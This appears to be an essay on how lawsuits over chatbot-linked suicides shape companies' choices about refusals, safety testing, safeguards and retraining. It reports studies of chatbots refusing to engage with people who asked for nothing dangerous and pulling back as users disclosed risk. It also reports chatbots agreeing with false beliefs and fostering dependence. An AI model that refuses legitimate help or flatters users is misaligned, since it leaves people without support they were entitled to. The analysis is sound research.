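A company can reduce its liability risk by teaching a chatbot to talk about suicide well or, more easily, by having it say as little as possible. Companies will be more tempted to choose the easier option if juries make them pay for deaths that would have happened anyway, because they can prevent those payments only by avoiding the people most likely to die.

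In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts, many of them by people describing suicidal thoughts. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to engage or only referred the person elsewhere. Across three sets of posts, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused 20.9% to 28.4% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 9.5% to 18.9%, and GPT-4o-mini 3.3% to 7.0%, while the other five models rarely refused.

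Those three models came out before the Raines sued, so the ChatGPT suits can't have caused their refusals. The rates also cover replies to single posts, as judged by another model. But some models clearly refuse to help people who have asked for nothing dangerous.

Answering more often isn't enough to make a model safe. When Goel and colleagues told the models which suicide-related themes each Reddit post contained, Llama's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one flagged problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Instructions written with clinicians, however, reduced flagged problems in 22 of 24 comparisons and also reduced refusals among the models that refused most. A company that relies on refusals for safety may therefore be overlooking a better option.

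Chatbots can also be cautious about the wrong questions. PsyPost describes a study in which Gemini directly answered only 25% of the questions that clinicians considered very low risk, such as those about suicide statistics, while ChatGPT and Claude answered all of them. But according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, ChatGPT also directly answered 78% of high-risk questions, yet hesitated when asked things like where to find good online resources for suicidal thoughts. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports a more worrying pattern, in which the chatbot pulled back as people revealed more.

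It's less clear how much refusals hurt users. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to neutral. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news or on Reddit, so ordinary refusals may be less upsetting.

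There is also no good evidence that the lawsuits have made chatbots refuse more. In January 2026, with many suits pending, OpenAI promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Customers dislike being lectured, and C(x) includes the cost of losing them.

Character.AI made the clearest retreat when it decided to end open-ended chats for everyone under 18. The decision protects some teenagers but takes the chats away from others who were using the app harmlessly. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called it a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company hadn't addressed how a sudden loss of access might affect young people who had become dependent.

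### Does liability discourage companies from testing?

In one version of Martin's story, his best evidence is a tester's memo, so a cynical lawyer might advise the company not to run the test next time.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) warned in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that if a plaintiff has to prove that a company was reckless or knew of a danger, the company might protect itself by not looking into what its model says or why. Even correcting the model can count against the company, since the correction shows that someone knew about the problem.

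Suppose there is an even chance that a new model has a tendency that would cause $100 million in harm. A test costs $1 million and a fix costs $30 million. If the company doesn't test, it expects to pay for 20% of any harm, so its expected cost is $10 million. If it tests and finds the problem, a memo will record the finding, which might raise that share to 60%. Leaving the problem alone would then cost the company an expected $60 million, so it would spend $30 million on the fix. Its expected cost with testing is therefore $16 million, which is $1 million for the test plus half of $30 million. Not testing saves the company an expected $6 million but exposes the public to $50 million in expected harm.

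Now suppose juries treat failing to test as seriously as ignoring a memo. The company then has a 60% chance of paying in either case. Not testing would cost it $30 million on average, so it runs the test.

This is the best argument for judging a company by what it should have known, as negligence law already does. Henderson and colleagues add that courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But Martin has more to prove if the company never ran a test, so the company may still face less legal risk by skipping the test than by running it and ignoring the result.

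Another proposal is a safe harbor, which would shield companies from liability if they follow agreed best practices. This could make testing an advantage in court, but someone has to decide what the practices are. Partnership on AI (2026), which wants to develop shared guidance, says the industry still disagrees about how to identify suicidal thoughts and how to reply appropriately. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. A safe harbor written now might protect whatever the largest companies already do.

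A legislature can also require the tests. Once the risk assessments and audits in Adam's Law take effect, a company won't be able to avoid a bad result just by not testing. It could still choose easy tests, unless the auditors object. Another possibility is to keep some safety reviews out of court, as many states do for hospitals' reviews of their own doctors. That would encourage honesty inside the company, but it might also keep Martin from using the memo in court.

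Developers have reason to fear creating evidence that plaintiffs can use. The Raines use test scores that OpenAI published, and Garcia used warnings from Google's employees. But OpenAI has publicly added tests since the suits began. In October 2025 it made emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide part of its standard testing for new models. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company has begun publishing results on how its models treat users under 18. These steps count against the idea that liability stops testing altogether, though outsiders can't see which tests a company decided not to run.

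Settlements also hide information that other developers could learn from and that insurers need to set premiums. Garcia and the companies didn't publish their settlement terms, and the case ended before a trial could show how Character.AI had trained its models. If a particular training reward had made the chatbot cling to users, other developers could still be using the same one. After a plane crash, investigators publish what went wrong so that airlines can learn from it, but nobody has to do that after a chatbot case settles.

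### Changing the model or adding something on top

A jury can easily see that a chatbot had no crisis button, but a tendency to flatter that it learned in training is harder to prove and to remove. Companies therefore have a reason to add visible safeguards instead of changing the model.

Several of the changes fit that prediction. OpenAI's parental controls help only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Google's crisis panel stays available for the rest of the conversation, but Engadget notes that the user can dismiss it. Google says Gemini had already referred Jonathan Gavalas to a hotline many times. An easier way to call one wouldn't change the story his father says Gemini was telling him.

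Added safeguards can fail as well. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes tests in which the service showed crisis alerts inconsistently, even when users shared specific plans for self-harm. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that chatbots have become better at recognizing suicide risk, but that helpful and harmful material increasingly appear in the same reply. A chatbot may urge someone to seek support and then supply the suicide-related writing they requested. This is a limited improvement over older systems, which more often supplied the writing without the advice.

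Companies have also changed the models themselves. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 in its October 2025 update. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% in difficult conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional reliance. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) say in *An update on our mental health work* that Google has trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs. That training relates much more directly to what Gavalas's father complains about than the crisis panel does.

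These are the companies' own accounts. In December 2025, eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reported that British psychologists still found troubling and sometimes dangerous advice in the free version of ChatGPT. But the strong form of the prediction, that companies would only add filters and disclaimers, is wrong.

Henderson and colleagues expected the law to distort technical choices more directly. Under Section 230, a company might be immune if its system only quotes other people's web pages, even if it quotes something terrible, but might lose that immunity if it trains the system to write something better. The law could therefore push companies toward worse systems. They also thought companies might spend money on boilerplate warnings instead of accuracy, and that strict rules about false statements might produce chatbots that say only nice things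 about people.

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues wrote that courts had not applied product liability to "pure speech". Judge Conway came close in 2025 when she let Garcia sue over the design of a chatbot app. A design claim under strict liability doesn't depend on what the company knew, so ignorance protects it less. Section 230 has mattered less in the chatbot cases than Henderson and colleagues expected. Their worry about boilerplate warnings has held up better, since OpenAI's warnings helped it win *Walters*.

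### Dependence and other harms that are hard to sue over

Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for a year and gradually stops seeing friends may have lost a great deal, but he probably has no viable legal claim. Courts don't usually compensate loneliness alone, and he would struggle to prove that the chatbot caused it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Even if a tenth of them were worse off, almost none would sue.

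In the model, q is close to zero for this kind of harm. Suppose a chatbot causes $100 million a year in harm through suicides, for which the company pays half the time, and $200 million through dependence, for which it never pays. A filter costing $10 million would prevent $60 million of the harm from suicides. Retraining the model to be less clingy would cost $40 million and prevent $50 million of the harm from suicides and $150 million of the harm from dependence.

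| Invented yearly figures | Filter | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $40 million |
| Harm prevented | $60 million | $200 million |
| Damages the company avoids | $30 million | $25 million |
| Net gain to the company | $20 million | −$15 million |
| Net gain to everyone | $50 million | $160 million |

The company installs the filter, although retraining would do far more good.

In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Zhang (2024) argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can reduce many of the risks of harmful content, and that courts should require tangible harm, not hypothetical risks. He is right that a court could justify almost anything by imagining a small harm to millions of people. But competition works less well against dependence than against wrong answers, because people may leave a chatbot they catch making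 mistakes but want to keep one they are attached to.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who mourned GPT-4o as a companion. One wrote that "it's continuity, trust, and healing for thousands of us", and some said it had helped them with anxiety or depression. They may be right, which makes the size of the loss, L, very hard to estimate. A court that treated all attachment as damage would ignore these users' accounts of their own lives.

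State attorneys general can sue over some of this harm because they don't have to prove each user's injury, and the settlement with Meta shows that such cases can be expensive. Legislatures can act without proving any injury, as California did when it limited how long minors can talk to chatbots.

Private lawsuits may indirectly limit users' dependence on chatbots. The families say that this dependence led to the deaths, so a company that wants to avoid such suits has a reason to reduce it. OpenAI's new tests for emotional reliance are consistent with that explanation, though the company had already been studying the subject.

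A company could also learn to avoid only the failures that lawyers look for, and its model might end up mainly protecting itself from blame, as in Anthropic's hypothetical example. One check is whether the model also improves on failures that nobody has sued over.

Keeman and Keeman (2026) give a small example of how to do this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They ran 14 emotional conversations five times each with three OpenAI models and had an automated system score the replies out of 10. From GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, empathy hardly changed, crisis detection rose from 8.41 to 9.20, and the score for avoiding harmful or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation about panic attacks, the advice score fell from 9.68 to 7.64.

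Pressure from lawsuits over suicides could produce this pattern of better crisis detection and worse advice about problems that rarely lead to one. It can't explain these results, because GPT-5-mini came out shortly before the Raines sued. The same comparison on models trained since then would be more informative, especially if it included behavior that no family has yet complained about, and the auditors under Adam's Law could ask for it.
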